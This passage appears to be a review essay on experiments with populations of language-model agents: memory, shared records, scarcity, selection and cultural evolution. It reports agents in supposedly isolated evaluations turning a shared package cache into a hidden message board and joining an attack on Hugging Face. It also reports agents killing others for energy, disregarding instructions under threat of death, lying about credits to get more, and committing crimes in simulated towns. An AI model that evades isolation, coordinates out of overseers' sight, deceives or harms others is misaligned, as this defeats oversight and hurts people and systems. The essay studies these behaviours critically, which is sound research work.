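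The agents also had to explain their choices, and the researchers used a program to score the tone of every sentence in these explanations that contained a word such as "past" or "history", from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average fell from 0.60 with no history to −0.24 with a history of three encounters. It also fell during the first 30 steps, from 0.49 to −0.09. The researchers conclude that the model itself interprets a longer history more negatively. The scores don't establish this, because about half of the agents start as defectors, so a longer history gives agents more defections to mention from the beginning. A direct test would show the model histories of different lengths with the same share of defections.

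It is also unclear why personalities made such a difference. Hishiki and colleagues think that disagreeable or neurotic agents start the distrust and that history then spreads it. In the runs with one past encounter, more agreeable agents did cooperate more (a correlation of 0.55). But assigning personalities both makes the agents different and puts words like "neuroticism" in every prompt. Giving all agents the same average scores would separate these effects. Without personalities, cooperation still fell by almost half, though it did not collapse. All these results come from one model, because the researchers left out their runs with a second model, Gemma 3, pending further validation.

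### Longer histories in a network

More history can hinder agents even when they have no reason to distrust each other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents play the naming game with ten letters and the same rewards as in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. Each agent could meet only three fixed neighbours. In four "decentralized" networks, short paths connected the whole population. Four "centralized" networks had longer paths, and many of their agents belonged to tight clusters with few links to the rest. Agents saw their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. The researchers ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for 432 runs of 1,600 pairings each, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

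| Encounters remembered | Final matches, decentralized | Final matches, centralized | Pairings until settled, decentralized | Pairings until settled, centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

A population counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if that level was more than one. By this measure, the centralized populations with a long history settled fastest, but on several competing letters. In both types of network, a longer history left more letters in use.

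This is partly because the agents mostly chose the letter that their partners had used most often in remembered encounters. Suppose an agent remembers only partners who said Q, and all its neighbours now switch to M. M will have a majority in its memory after two more meetings if it remembers two encounters, but only after six if it remembers ten.

Agents that connect two clusters constantly receive conflicting evidence. Suppose such an agent has two neighbours who always say Q and one who always says M, and it chooses the letter it remembers hearing most often, breaking ties at random. It would choose M a third of the time if it remembered two encounters, but only about 14% of the time if it remembered ten. With the longer history, it rarely carries M into its own cluster, so both letters survive. In all eight networks, these bridging agents matched their partners less often than other agents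 did.

Other models would probably behave similarly. When shown 240 of the histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini chose the same letter as Gemini in about 95% and 94% of cases, but the researchers did not rerun whole populations with either model.

Neither game gave the agents anything to improve, such as a technique or tool. Their history was a list of past choices, which may help an agent predict its neighbours. These experiments show how history can damage cooperation and agreement, but they don't test whether it helps a population accumulate knowledge. In TerraLingua, by contrast, lineages deepened fastest when agents saw a longer history.

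### Private notes and shared notes

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, compared private and shared notes. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a store where they could list, read and write entries. The prompt described the store as an aid for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents. Two of the tasks were self-contained, and the other two were halves of one calculation. In one run, the first of the two agents with linked tasks had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by a number it did not have. The second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and needed the first agent's 34. Each saved its own result, checked the store again, found an entry with the name it needed, and submitted the product, 1,326.

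Both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with a shared store, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher built independently. They never found it with a private store that looked the same. This is unsurprising, since neither agent could work out the other's number alone. The more informative result is that their use of the shared store depended on a clause in the prompt that asked them to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50, in both versions. They looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and did not look again.

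Models also differed in whether they saved an intermediate result. But when another agent's entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs. A shared record therefore depends on agents both writing things down and coming back to look. This may partly explain why Moltbook's archive of posts, which every agent could read, did not serve as a shared memory.

Stigmergy can also arise where nobody wants it. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated during OpenAI evaluations noticed each other's traces in a shared software package cache and turned it into a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation in which the evaluator METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

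### A shared store that decays

Jones and Hauert gave their agents no history or private notes, so the agents could learn about the past only through shared text and messages. Each run had three agents, which started each of 100 cycles with an empty context. Their prompt described them as curious and creative and included the instruction "Explore and play!" A second message contained the cycle number and a request to continue their work. Each agent could write up to 5,000 characters per cycle, in messages or in a store of named entries. Five runs used two Kimi K2 agents and one Gemini 3 Flash agent, and five used one agent each of Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

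After every cycle, the simulation damages the stored text. If an entry is *a* cycles old, the probability of corruption for its letters and digits is

1/(1 + *e*^(−0.5(*a* − 10)))

An entry is about 3% decayed after three cycles, 50% after ten and 95% after sixteen, when the simulation deletes it. Its punctuation and name stay intact until then. Messages decay in the same way. To keep anything longer, agents have to read it and write it again.

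The groups developed three ways of doing this:

| Strategy | Runs | How the group stored its past | Corrupted share of the stored text that agents read | Share of written text that no agent read again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 4 | Adding to a few large entries | 38–52% | 2–9% |
| Writers | 4 | Filling in a set of entries each cycle and reading it in the next | 5–18% | 5–31% |
| Explorers | 2 | Creating hundreds of entries with descriptive names, and using the list of names as a map | 20–41% | 36–43% |

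Both combinations of models produced all three strategies, so the choice of models did not by itself determine how a group kept its records. The explorers exploited a gap in the decay rule, which degrades the text under a name but leaves the name readable.

The researchers searched for distinctive names, phrases and invented words to find out whether anything outlasted the store. A term passed if it occurred at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap of more than ten cycles, and in only one run. Some names lasted for almost a whole run, and the terms that passed included "Ghost-Orchard", "Memory Palace" and "Void Garden". The limit on gaps makes it less likely that a model forgot a word and later invented it again. The restriction to one run is meant to exclude words that the models favour anyway, but with only ten runs it cannot exclude all of them, and "Earth", "User" and "Latin"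 also passed.

A second test looked for longer patterns. The researchers cut each run's text into passages of 1,000 characters, used embeddings to find passages with similar meanings, and checked whether sequences of passages matched earlier ones in the same order. They combined this with a measure of how much the sequences varied in length. Over distances of more than 15 cycles, all ten runs had higher total scores than 100 shuffled versions of the same text.

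However, shuffled text is an easy baseline to beat. Some groups used the same template in every cycle, such as an overview, a scene and a reflection, so their text repeats sequences in order even if no idea carries over from one cycle to the next. A stricter baseline would keep each cycle's text intact and shuffle only the order of the cycles.

A comparison with human books also suggests that the agents repeated themselves heavily. Each run produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about as much as a novel, and the researchers compared these texts with popular and obscure books from Project Gutenberg. The agents' texts repeated sequences more than either group of books did, and their longest repeated sequences were much longer. The repeated sequences also varied more in length than those in the books, so the agents were not simply stuck in one short loop.

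Jones and Hauert point out that they had few runs and none without decay, so they cannot tell whether decay caused the rewriting. Without an instruction like "Explore and play!" in the prompt, agents tended to check their messages, find nothing and conclude that they had nothing to do. One tool's description also mentioned other agents "you can collaborate with", so the cooperation was less spontaneous than in the arithmetic experiment.

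This is fairly good evidence that agents without memory of their own can preserve ideas by rewriting them. But it is weak evidence of cumulative culture, because a name can survive for 80 cycles without anything improving. Jones and Hauert suggest putting a task in the store, which would make improvement measurable.

People who build on each other's traces can have similar difficulties. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues (2026) asked about 40 anonymous participants to write a story and a discussion paper together. The texts were creative and diverse but not very coherent, and the researchers recommend giving participants more time and marking the text to guide later contributors.

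### Devices as shared records

Improvement is easier to recognize if the records are devices that either work or fail. In SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, hundreds of initially identical agents build devices in a shared space and write the programs that control them. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the researchers then remove the agents, and the simulator tests the devices under disturbances the agents had not seen. TerraLingua's energy hub, which could not work, would fail such a test.

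The agents saw only what was near them and nobody assigned them roles, but they divided into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, and changed roles as their technologies matured. They built some devices together and inherited control programs, which they read and ran again. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing device, rather than when another agent told it about one, so agents passed on earlier work mainly through the devices themselves. Stephen Downes (2026) quotes the paper's description of a mature society as "modular technological neighborhoods" linked by a few hubs and connectors.

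Pal and colleagues compared these societies with agents that searched alone, taking the best result from many separate attempts. This baseline is demanding because, if a lone agent has a 5% chance of finding an excellent design, at least one of 50 will find one 92% of the time without any communication. The lone searchers' best device remained competitive with the societies' best, but the societies developed a broader and more resilient range of devices. The paper calls this a "bounded form of swarm advantage". When the researchers added explicit ways to pass on culture, agents collaborated more, but whether their devices worked better depended on the measure and the timescale.

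Sharing can also speed up the search for a single best result. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics project, agents that could read each other's posts reached every threshold of a numerical score, while isolated agents missed some thresholds and reached the others hours later. An isolated agent typically followed one line of search in small steps. The result may differ from SwarmWorld's because the agents here had a shared score, which let them see immediately which lines of search were worth joining.

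### When a record preserves errors or resentment

Shared records can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries, especially when readers can't check what they find. In the arithmetic experiment, two agents with self-contained tasks both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. The first agent then read 77 where it had written 52. It could redo the calculation, so it dismissed the 77 and submitted the correct answer. The agents that each had half a calculation couldn't check entries this way because neither knew the number its partner had started from. A wrong entry would probably have led them to a wrong answer. Similarly, when TerraLingua's agents read that all food was deadly, they could test the warning only by eating some.

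Software development makes checking easier, because agents can run code and test it. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes Genesis, a system in which the project persists while each agent works on it only for a limited time. Over several days, agents used it to build compilers, which are programs that translate code for a machine. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) warns that teams without central verification can propagate errors. In its design, agents coordinate through a shared board, and reviewing agents decide which changes enter the project. This review resembles Soros and Stanley's minimal criterion, since a change must pass a test before others can build on it. However, part of the organization then comes from the designer.

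Forgetting helped in the prisoner's dilemma because records of how others behaved are harder to check than programs. An agent can rerun an old program, but it must risk another loss to find out whether a former defector would now cooperate. If it never takes that risk, the old defection keeps shaping its behaviour long after it has stopped being good evidence.

However, forgetting everything at the same rate would be a poor rule. A decaying record loses useful procedures along with old grudges unless somebody keeps rewriting the procedures, and repeated rewriting can introduce small biases, as in the telephone game. In the notebook, the agents should keep a program for checking claims and retest it periodically, but a complaint about who deleted whose entry on day 12 could safely expire.

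None of these experiments compared all three kinds of memory in the same population. Researchers could do this by giving groups of agents a problem too large for a single agent to solve, and letting each group use only a history, only private notes, or only a shared record. As in the notebook example, they could then delete early entries from some of the shared records to see whether later agents depended on those entries.

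## What do scarcity and the risk of death change?

An agent loses nothing by filling the shared notebook with useless entries. Suppose instead that an agent uses one unit of energy for every entry it writes, gains five for catching a real error, and stops for good when it runs out. Agents that kept writing thank-you notes would then run out of energy. Agents would also have a reason to divide the work, because two agents that look for the same error waste one search. A useless checking procedure would tend to disappear along with the agents that rely on it. Limited resources might therefore keep a population from stagnating.

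But scarcity and the risk of death also make it dangerous to try anything new. If one new procedure in ten works, an agent with the resources for 30 attempts has only a 4% chance of failing every time. An agent with the resources for five has a 59% chance, and it dies if all five fail. A poor population may have to repeat what already works, or may die out before it finds something better. Abundant food does not guarantee survival either, since TerraLingua's populations died out sooner when they had it.

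### Whether agents share or attack

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Here the agents are language models. Moving uses 2 units of energy, a piece of food provides 50, and having a child uses 150. Agents can give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs. An agent dies if its energy drops below zero. The prompt lists these rules but sets no goal.

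In runs of 1,000 steps with at most 60 agents, behaviour depended on the model. GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked each other, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and rarely shared. Once the GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and their population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed where they were. GPT-4o agents kept exploring even when energy was plentiful.

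The researchers then placed two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy, and provided no food. They repeated this with one sentence added to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
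| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are multiples of a sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% would then be a drop from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami write that aggression emerged only in larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

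They also conclude that models have absorbed survival instincts from human text. This is possible, but the prompt presented killing as a way to get energy, and in a world without food, killing could delay the killer's death by at most 20 steps. There were no matching trials with food, so the results do not show how much of the aggression scarcity caused. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked in the larger runs, where food was available.

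Another of their tests better isolated the risk of death. Agents had to fetch a treasure, and in one version the prompt included a warning that crossing a poison zone on the way would soon kill them. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. A threat of death can therefore change how some models act even if nobody has told them to survive.

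In *The Energy Society*, five small models use energy to generate text and earn it by answering exam questions, which are worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Each token uses 0.015 units times the square root of the model's size in billions of weights, so 1,000 tokens use 30 units for a model with 4 billion weights and 45 for one with 9 billion. Agents that solve the same question split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some.

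The researchers told agents to maximize either their own energy or the group's total. They ran each condition five times, for 30 rounds each. Agents recommended actions to one another at the start of each round, except in some conditions where the researchers removed this discussion. The table gives the average number of rounds in which each model was active.

| Model | Own energy | Group's energy | Own energy, no discussion | Group's energy, no discussion |
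|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 23.6 |
| Sum (at most 150) | 109.2 | 112.2 | 132.8 | 142.8 |

With discussion, agents that maximized their own energy never donated. When the goal was to maximize the group's energy, Gemma spent 29% of its actions on donations, and nearly all donations went to the two larger models. The group's total active rounds rose by only three, because the donations moved energy from agents that used it well to agents that used it badly.

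The risk of deactivation seems to have prompted the donations. Agents donated energy only to revive others. When the researchers removed the extra energy charge for larger models, which also reduced the energy charged per token by at least 50% for every agent, no agent ran out of energy and none donated under either instruction.

Halving the number of questions from twelve to six per round had much less effect. The three smaller models still survived every round when they competed. But six questions were still enough for the five agents, since each could attempt only one per round. The change therefore reduced the agents' choice more than it made work scarce.

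### When organizing costs more than it earns

Under pressure, discussion helped the agents coordinate but shortened their survival. Without it, competing agents chose the same question 21.0 times per run instead of 12.8, although part of the increase arose because more agents were still active. They also attempted fewer hard questions, 20% instead of 38%. They survived longer because the recommendations had lost the agents more energy than the better coordination brought in.

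A shared rule can also be too cautious. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a lake in which agents must catch enough fish to eat but leave enough to breed. If *R* fish remain after the catch and the lake can hold *K*, the stock grows by *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*) before the next round, where *r* is the growth rate. The stock therefore grows fastest when *R* is half of *K*.

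Suppose a lake can hold 100 fish and the agents together need to eat four per round. The agents can take at most five fish per round without running down the stock in the researchers' poor lake, where *r* = 0.2, and 15 in the rich lake, where *r* = 0.6. Catching ten per round would therefore wipe out the fish in the poor lake but not in the rich one, while catching three would starve the agents in both.

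The researchers did not explain these dynamics to the language-model agents, which had to learn from their own results and those of others. Agents could also punish each other at a cost, and every round they proposed and voted on a rule for the group. Some agents started with an altruistic attitude, such as wanting to preserve the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed. The researchers tested seven models and ran each condition ten times.

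In the poor lake, populations of the larger models survived longer if they started out altruistic, while populations of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting attitude. In the rich lake, smaller models often did better if they started out selfish, and some altruistic populations starved because they caught too little. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time in the rich lake, compared with 2% for the starting attitude.

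In the rich lake, populations of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 populations often reached the 50-round limit. The GPT-4o and Claude populations settled on cautious rules early, and the GPT-4o populations hardly changed their target afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 populations adjusted their target quickly and later raised it a little. So agreeing on a rule did not keep a population alive if it then failed to revise the rule.

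Populations with some means of coordination still lasted longer, on average, than those with none. In tests with three models, populations that could neither vote nor see how others had fared lasted an average of 16.2 rounds. Those that could only see how others had fared lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o populations lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models.

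### Five towns under the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the most widely reported experiment, put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and a memory that lasted all 15 days. The agents also had more than 120 tools and a town hall where proposals needed 70% approval to pass.

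An agent constantly loses energy and dies when it reaches zero. Recharging requires credits, and each agent starts with three. Agents can earn more at regular events, where they present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant, so survival depends partly on persuading neighbours. They can also ask for credits or steal them. The town hall can vote to remove an agent, so not every death came from running out of energy.

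The following figures for survival, crime and voting come from the company's own report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% (332 votes on 58 proposals) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 55–85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 55–85% |
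| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | No votes |

Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but does not say how many, and the figures describe one run per town that it considered representative. The company says the numbers varied between runs but the overall behaviour did not. The other runs would be the best evidence for this, because the ten agents in a town influence each other, which makes each 15-day run a single observation. Some of the published figures also disagree. The company's report gives 352 crimes in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues break down only 237.

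Crime does not explain which towns survived. Ten Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok agents' rate would also have been about 4.6 if all ten had lived for four days, yet all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive.

Most of the crimes were probably not a means of survival, despite the title of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Of the 237 crimes in the breakdown for the mixed town, only 24 were thefts, and neither punching an agent nor burning a building provides credits. The prompt gave agents a different reason for violence by listing punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", though it added that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's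 role was to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations. Malwarebytes, a security company, points out that the researchers forbade theft and violence but gave agents the tools for both.

Scarcity more plausibly explains the lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits. In the Claude town, which had no crimes, they found 18 messages in which agents falsely claimed to have no credits left, usually while asking others for one. That was more than in any other town. They confirmed only three such messages in the Gemini town, where all ten agents also lived to the end.

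The company concludes from the mixed town that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours. Its main example is a Claude agent called Kade, which committed no violations in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened it once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and they look more like retaliation than a new norm. Grok agents changed more. Their violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, but this comparison involves only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles.

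Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup, has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It sells verified agents to businesses, and its report argues that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures. Results that make ordinary agents look unpredictable support that argument. But the company has released the prompts, configurations and logs of the reported runs, so others can check its counts. Independent comment has added little so far. Euronews (2026) describes the rules and outcomes, and Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) relies on the company's own staff to interpret them.

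Even if every figure is right, the experiment compares models, not levels of scarcity, because all five towns had the same energy rules. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the researchers chose cheaper versions and the Grok agents ran on one that does not reason before it acts.

### Permanent ruin and crowded niches

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, published two predictions and the criteria for judging them before running the experiments. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

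One prediction concerned betting markets, where one agent's gain is another's loss. In each round, the world is in one of eight equally likely states, and each agent spreads its wealth over them as bets. The agents that bet on the true state share the pool in proportion to their bets on it. Suppose agent A gets a clue each round that rules out four states and bets a quarter of its wealth on each of the other four, while agent B gets no clue and bets an eighth on every state. A always bets twice as large a share of its wealth on the true state as B does, so A's wealth doubles relative to B's each round. If they start equal, A has 1,024 times as much as B after ten rounds.

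In general, the difference between two agents' growth rates should equal the difference in how much they know, with both measured in natural logarithms. Here both differences are ln 2, or 0.693. The prediction held across four arrangements of clues, with a largest discrepancy of 0.046, just within the permitted 0.05. However, the two differences are equal by definition when agents report correct probabilities, so the test mainly confirms that the model can work out those probabilities.

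Qian also ran markets in which agents placed bets for 40 rounds. When three agents received the same clue with different amounts of noise, the best-informed one ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. But a supporting prediction failed, because two agents with identical clues ended up equally rich in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. Agents often bet everything on one state, so a single unlucky bet left them with nothing and no way to recover. An observer could therefore mistake a lucky survivor for a better strategist.

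The other prediction was that a population would respond gradually to incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 0 gave a bonus *γ*, and a separate reward rose to a peak of 12*g* at position 12. Agents also earned a point for standing with their neighbours. If *V* is the variance of the agents' positions, their average distance from position 0 should be proportional to *Vg*/*γ*, so a slightly larger bonus would bring the population slightly closer to it.

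Qian counts this prediction as neither confirmed nor refuted, because the formula requires agents to remain spread out and they did not. The variance stayed below the required 5.31 in all 72 runs, and its median was zero. When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 in every run. When the peak reward was much larger, they gathered at or near position 12. Between these cases, the outcome could vary from run to run. With *γ* = 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven populations ended near the peak and one near position 0.

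The population clearly lost its variety, but the payoffs encouraged this. A position gave every agent the full reward no matter how many others stood there, and agents earned extra for standing together. If the agents had to divide a fixed reward, the bonus of 6 would give each of 20 agents only 0.3, and many would do better elsewhere. Scarcity of this kind could preserve variety by reducing the reward for doing what everyone else does. Qian's experiment would be easy to repeat with divided rewards.

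### Surviving without inventing anything

In these studies, the evidence that models differ is stronger than the evidence about the effects of scarcity. In the two-agent trials and the towns, models behaved very differently under identical scarcity. The fishery experiment varied both the model and the level of scarcity, and a richer lake helped some models much more than others. The clearest effect of scarcity is that agents gave energy away when others had run out, but mostly when the researchers had told them to care about the group. None of the experiments tested whether populations invent more when resources are scarce.

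Survival is a poor measure of whether agents build things that later agents can use. All the agents in the Claude town survived, and the town added 32 articles to its constitution. But across all five towns, agents added only two new tools, and used one six times and the other three times. In the energy simulation, the small competing models stayed active for all 30 rounds by answering questions, but created nothing that later agents could use.

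Elaborate organization also does not mean that a population can sustain itself. The mixed town lost seven of its ten agents, yet it produced 15 new constitutional articles and more public writing than any other town. Its survivors approved the creation of a new agent called Lux and spent several days preparing for its arrival, with a welcome protocol and an open letter, but Lux never appeared.

Agents in the towns had little reason to invent, because they could earn credits by impressing their neighbours and no shortage required a new tool. A better test would reward agents for solving problems their existing tools cannot solve, vary the supply of energy, and count the inventions that later agents reuse. It would also have to vary what newcomers inherit, because the death of unsuccessful agents improves a population only if newcomers inherit the strategies of successful ones.

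## What does selection add?

When the model's weights are fixed, a new agent can inherit only text, such as a system prompt, a personality description, a strategy, a memory file or a program. Selection occurs if some of these texts are copied more than others because of their content.

In some experiments, researchers impose selection by scoring every variant and copying the best, much as Avida's users chose which functions to reward. Selection can also arise within the system, as in Tierra, where programs that copied themselves faster left more offspring. In the notebook example, an editor who replaced the worst error-finders every evening would be imposing selection, whereas it would arise from within if agents copied the procedures they found useful. Many experiments combine the two. The difference matters for open-endedness because a population can exhaust the rewards of a fixed score,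 as happened in Avida, while agents that select each other can keep changing what succeeds.

### Generosity across ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents choose how many of their units to give a partner, who receives twice that number. Roles alternate and no pair meets twice, so a donor cannot expect repayment from the agent it gives to. The donor sees what its partner last gave, what the receiver of that gift had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. If everyone always gave everything, average wealth would reach 30,720 units, but an agent that keeps its units does better in the short run.

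After each game, the richest half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. This continues for ten generations. The researchers impose the rule for survival, but which strategy makes an agent rich depends on the other agents.

The outcome depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of five runs. With GPT-4o it declined in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose and then collapsed in several runs. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs some minimum of initial generosity. This is plausible, but with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the two failures would also be the two that started least generous, even if initial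 generosity had no effect.

Strategies grew longer over the generations, especially Claude's. One from the tenth generation opened with a donation of 62%, then weighted the three earlier donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, and included a rule to give more in the last 14% of rounds. Agents did not know how long the game would last, so that rule never took effect, which shows that a more elaborate strategy is not necessarily better.

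It is also unclear how much selection contributed. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Each model may simply have shifted the strategies toward its own biases as it rewrote them, whichever agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. Choosing the survivors at random would test this, because cooperation should then stop growing if selection was responsible. No direct replication seems to have appeared, though *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a similar game in which agents can gossip publicly.

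### Evolving personalities and animal names

In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) used personality descriptions about ten words long as genes, such as "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." A small model, Llama 2, read each description and chose whether to cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, which gave the agent a fixed strategy. Thirty agents played each other, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring. The model rewrote 5% of inherited descriptions to sound either more cooperative or more selfish, chosen at random. Because the direction was random, biased rewriting is less likely to explain any change in cooperation here than in the donor game, although rewrites in one direction may have been stronger than those in the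 other.

Over 1,000 generations, populations swung between selfishness and cooperation. In one of the 15 runs, the share of cooperative choices stayed near 5% for about 300 generations, reached 75% around generation 850, and fell to 15% within another 50 generations. The share averaged 31% across all runs. Most populations changed little for long periods.

In a control experiment, mutations changed the 16 choices directly, without a description. Cooperation averaged 50%, and Suzuki and Arita report less stagnation. The cooperation rates of the two experiments can be compared, but their stagnation can't, because change was measured as a distance between sentence embeddings in the first and between lists of 16 choices in the second, and these distances have no common scale. The selfish descriptions also differed widely between runs but produced much the same behaviour, so a population's language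 can stay varied even when its behaviour does not.

*Evolutionary Ecology of Words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025) describes a later model in which the inherited text was just the name of an animal. Agents were placed on a grid, and Gemma 2 was asked which of two neighbouring agents' animals was stronger. The loser took the winner's word. At each step, every word also had a 5% chance of changing to the name of a similar species. Nobody ranked the animals in advance, so a word's success depended on the neighbouring words and on Gemma 2's answers.

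In ten runs with 80 agents and 300 steps, large animals such as blue whales, tigers and extinct sharks took over, sometimes very early. One longer run, with 200 agents and 2,000 steps, kept more variety. Blue whales made up 20–30% of the population at first, then the golden poison frog dominated until about step 1,700, and finally a malaria parasite reached 60%. In all, 3,704 names appeared.

That number is weaker evidence of continuing innovation than it looks. With 200 agents, 2,000 steps and a 5% mutation rate, the model supplied about 20,000 new words, so thousands of names would probably have appeared even if every contest had a random winner. Some names were also synonyms, such as "orca" and "killer whale". The succession of dominant species is better evidence, because rare words had to win contests to spread. But later species, such as a malaria parasite, did not build on earlier ones,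 such as frogs, and no word changed what other words could do.

The longer run also had a much larger grid, so variety may have lasted because agents rarely met. If agents were spread at random, each would have had on average about 2.5 neighbours in the short runs but 0.2 in the long one.

### Texts that repeat themselves

Texts can also spread without an external score or a contest. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly fed small models their own output until the same text kept returning. This took a median of 13 steps for the smallest model, with half a billion weights, and about 191 for Mistral 7B. The repeated texts were often polite offers of help. When three models took turns rewriting a pool of three texts from a declaration of human rights, the texts ended up being about faulty code for a web page.

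These experiments show convergence but are weak evidence of selection. In the single-model loops, as in the telephone game, texts did not compete, so an attractor explains the result. Stenzel and colleagues propose that larger pools could become "artificial cultures" in which ideas compete to be copied, but they did not test this. The text that spread through the public version of TerraLingua is a closer example of selection, because it contained an instruction to copy it.

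Najarro and colleagues suggest that markets, users or other agents could replace the experimenter's score as the means of selection. Spore.fun, an online project, tries to use a market this way. Its agents issue cryptocurrency tokens and are meant to reproduce if they do well. To show that the agents themselves evolved, its operators would have to separate the effects of inherited traits from those of human traders, who can raise a token's price for reasons unrelated to what its agent does.

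### Programs with a score and programs with opponents

Programs are easier to assess than personalities or polite phrases because they either work or fail. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents optimization problems and an external evaluator that scored each solution without revealing its scoring method. The agents worked in parallel and shared folders of scored attempts, notes and reusable tools. No agent was removed, but selection acted on the solutions because agents could see the scores and choose which attempt to develop. The agents also learned from failures, and on one problem they kept a folder of methods that had never worked.

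The hardest test was to speed up a program that originally needed 147,734 processor cycles. The best known version needed 1,363. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 got this down to 1,350, and four agents together reached 1,103. One agent noted that the current design could not go below 1,158 cycles because of one part of the processor, and suggested moving work elsewhere. The final result was below that limit, so the agents did change the design. Two-thirds of new records in the four-agent run started from another agent's version.

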